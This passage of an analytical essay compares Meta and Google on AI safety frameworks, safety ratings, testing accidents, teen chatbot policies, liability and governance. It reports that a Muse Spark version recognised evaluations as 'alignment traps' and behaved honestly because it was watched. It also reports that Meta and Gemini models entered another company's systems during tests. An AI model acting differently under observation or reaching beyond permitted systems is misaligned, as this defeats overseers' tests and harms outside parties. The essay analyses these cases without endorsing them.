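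Later documentation showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though Google judged that it hadn't reached the critical level. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. Writing up finished tests would have taken little work compared with training the model, so the delay suggests that Google gave the document a low priority. This is consistent with Google rushing, either to gain users or to build AGI. Google did better in November 2025, when it published a separate report on severe risks alongside Gemini 3 Pro.

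Meta announced its new framework and its first Safety & Preparedness Report, for Muse Spark, on the day it released the model. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised that these reports would explain its release decisions and the limits of its tests. Publishing the rules with the model made it easier to compare the two, but it left outsiders no time to object to the rules before Meta used them. Fortune (2026) singled out one result, a 98% refusal rate on a test related to biological weapons, which was far above the 80% in Meta's example.

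The most worrying result came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Apollo found that a near-release version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently with real users.

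Meta's framework lists this kind of awareness among the abilities that could make safety tests unreliable. Meta investigated and found early signs that the awareness might affect the model's behaviour in a few alignment tests, but not in tests for dangerous abilities. It decided this was no reason to delay the release. That may have been right, since a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and Meta deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. But the decision also shows how much the framework leaves to judgement when a model is ready and rivals are ahead.

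The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. A panel graded companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns for a pause in AI development, so it sets demanding standards.

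SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind in July 2025, 22% to 20%. It graded how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for that work. Google did better in the other grades, which also counted conduct and openness. Both sets of grades came out before the 2026 frameworks and Muse Spark.

### Accidents during testing

A Meta model entered another company's systems during a test in 2026, and so did a Gemini model. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the news about Meta's model came only days before Zuckerberg published his August essay. In it, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as evidence that open models help defenders, but he didn't mention the accident with Meta's own model.

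Rules that apply at release don't prevent an accident of this kind, because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. Meta says in its framework that loss of control is about as likely during internal use as after release, and it promises to report internal risks to the authorities where appropriate. Google's tracked level for stealth also covers internal use. But its safeguards against cyber misuse apply only to external release, because it assumes that background checks and access limits will deal with misuse by its own staff. Those measures don't help if the model does something its testers didn't intend.

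The accidents aren't good evidence about either company's motive. Testing a model's hacking ability is a safety precaution, and Chan and Ortutay report at least three recent cases in which AI models hacked other companies. A developer in a hurry may isolate its tests badly whether it wants a better product or AGI.

### Children and chatbots

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta rules document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the examples allowing such conversations mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

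By the end of the month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers and to direct those at risk of self-harm to expert help. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Meta gave up some use of its products, but only after the press and politicians had made the old policy damaging to keep.

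Court filings by the state of New Mexico, which Reuters described in January 2026, suggest that Zuckerberg himself approved minors' access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

The episode fits the product aim much better than the AGI aim. Companionship keeps people in the app, but a child's conversation with an invented character does little to advance general intelligence. The harm didn't drive users away, and Meta seems to have neglected it until it threatened the company's reputation.

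### What harm to teenagers cost Meta

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. The claims concerned Facebook and Instagram rather than AI models, but the settlement is a good test of whether liability makes Meta careful. The maximum payment is about 13% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and less than its operations bring in over two months.

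The comparison with Meta's earnings from young users is less favourable to the company. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion in advertising revenue from Americans under 18 in 2022. At that rate, the maximum payment equals nearly four years of this revenue, or almost ten years of profit if the profit margin was 40%. The estimate leaves out what Meta gained from teenagers who kept using its apps as adults.

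But the payment came late. The Wall Street Journal had published Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls in September 2021, nearly five years earlier. A manager in 2021 who foresaw an $18.59 billion payment five years later, and discounted it at 10% a year, would have valued it at

$$\frac{18.59}{1.1^5} \approx 11.5 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

If the manager saw only an even chance of having to pay, the expected cost would have been about $5.8 billion, while making Instagram less absorbing would have reduced revenue immediately. Liability therefore gave Meta some reason to act, but much less than if it had known it would pay the final sum.

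Google's closest case is YouTube. In 2019 Google paid $170 million, less than two days of Alphabet's profit that year, to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and New York State that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020, Google also stopped showing personalised ads on videos made for children, which reduced what those videos earned. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in a case about addiction found both Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

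In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters, and to hire its founders. Families later sued both companies over harm to teenagers, including suicides. Google argued that it had neither designed nor managed Character.AI's product, but both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. As at Meta, the harm came from a consumer product and the pressure came from courts. Meta's record on chatbots is worse because its own staff approved the rules for them.

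### Meta's delay of the Muse agent

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety and security work. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, but Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*, which draws on Reuters, makes clear that he meant the agent, which launched that month. Meta had already released the Muse Spark model in April.

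If Zuckerberg's account is right, this is the clearest case of Meta giving up time for safety. The direct cost was probably small. The agent was still losing money weeks after its launch, so the delay may have saved Meta some computing costs. But it left Meta less time to win users before competitors did.

A company with either aim would want an agent that does only what its user intends, so the delay alone is weak evidence of motive. But Zuckerberg gave a commercial explanation, saying that trust and alignment would increasingly distinguish successful agents and that labs that neglected them would fall behind.

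The delay is somewhat at odds with his warning in Meta's August essay against delaying American models by even a month, although that warning concerned national competition, not a single product. If Meta could wait several months to make an agent secure and still attract millions of users, a short delay can't always be ruinous.

### Calls for a slowdown

Zuckerberg disclosed the delay while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called on developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly, especially the ability to help improve AI itself. Mediafax reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg replied that each company should ensure its own technology was safe. He said Meta had delayed Muse without first asking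 everyone else to delay their products.

He also argued that legal and financial liability gives companies enough reason to be careful. That is partly true for harms that users can prove in court, as the teenagers' settlement shows. It is much less true for a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay, or whose victims couldn't show which model had caused it. So his example of Muse doesn't address Amodei's main worry, which was self-improving AI inside laboratories, where there are no customers to complain.

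Zuckerberg said that the "significant majority" of Meta's computing power went to products for users rather than to self-improving systems. If true, this would be some of the best evidence that Meta mainly wants to build products. But he was defending Meta when he said it, and he gave no breakdown that outsiders could check.

There are respectable reasons to oppose a coordinated slowdown. Rivals who agree to limit what they sell may break competition law, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for exemptions from that law. An agreement might also favour whoever is ahead when it begins. But Zuckerberg's opposition also suited Meta's commercial interests, because the company was still catching up and had more to lose from a freeze than the leaders did.

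Hassabis has been more willing to slow down. At Davos in January 2026, he said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. This is consistent with wanting AGI but caring more about whether it arrives safely than about who builds it. A slower pace would also have suited Google, whose Gemini 3 was then among the strongest models. Because his support depends on others agreeing, Google has not had to give up anything for it so far. He no longer runs DeepMind's daily work, and his successor treats reaching AGI first as a fixed aim.

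Google limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon before opening it to the public on 10 November 2026. A limited release lets a company find problems while few people can misuse the model. It can also spread the demand for scarce chips or attract large customers before the general launch, and Google could have limited access for any of these reasons. Starting small can also be faster, because Google's framework allows it to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

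### Government review and Meta's board

The two companies have also treated government testing differently. Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*, citing The New York Times, reported in June 2026 that Meta was the only large American AI developer that hadn't agreed to voluntarily submit its models for federal testing. Google had agreed, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft. Officials had emailed Meta to ask it to cooperate.

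By August, Zuckerberg was proposing that labs share unfinished models with the government so that officials could examine them during training. Morris reports that Zuckerberg objected to the Trump administration's plan for a voluntary 30-day review, which he considered fairly long. Yet Meta had chosen to delay Muse for much longer. Zuckerberg seems to object more to someone else deciding how long Meta waits than to the wait itself, which is consistent with either aim.

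Google and Meta both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Signing improved both companies' reputations with the government with little sacrifice and may have helped them avoid stricter rules. Since rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI also signed, signing doesn't help distinguish a product company from one pursuing AGI.

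In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised board approval that would also let Meta's independent directors review whether each model met the safety criteria. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how to release superintelligence. Keeping that promise would mean changing who makes the final decision, because under the April framework Wang or the director of alignment and risk approves a release, and the board has only a general duty to oversee compliance.

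There is little public sign that Meta has done so. When Zuckerberg defended Meta's approach in September, he cited the Muse delay and independent experts who were reviewing its work, according to ETV Bharat, rather than any board decision. Muse Wonder came out two months after the promise and would have been an obvious first case. Published criteria and a record of the directors' decision on Wonder would show that they had used their new power. Even then, Zuckerberg would control enough votes to replace them.
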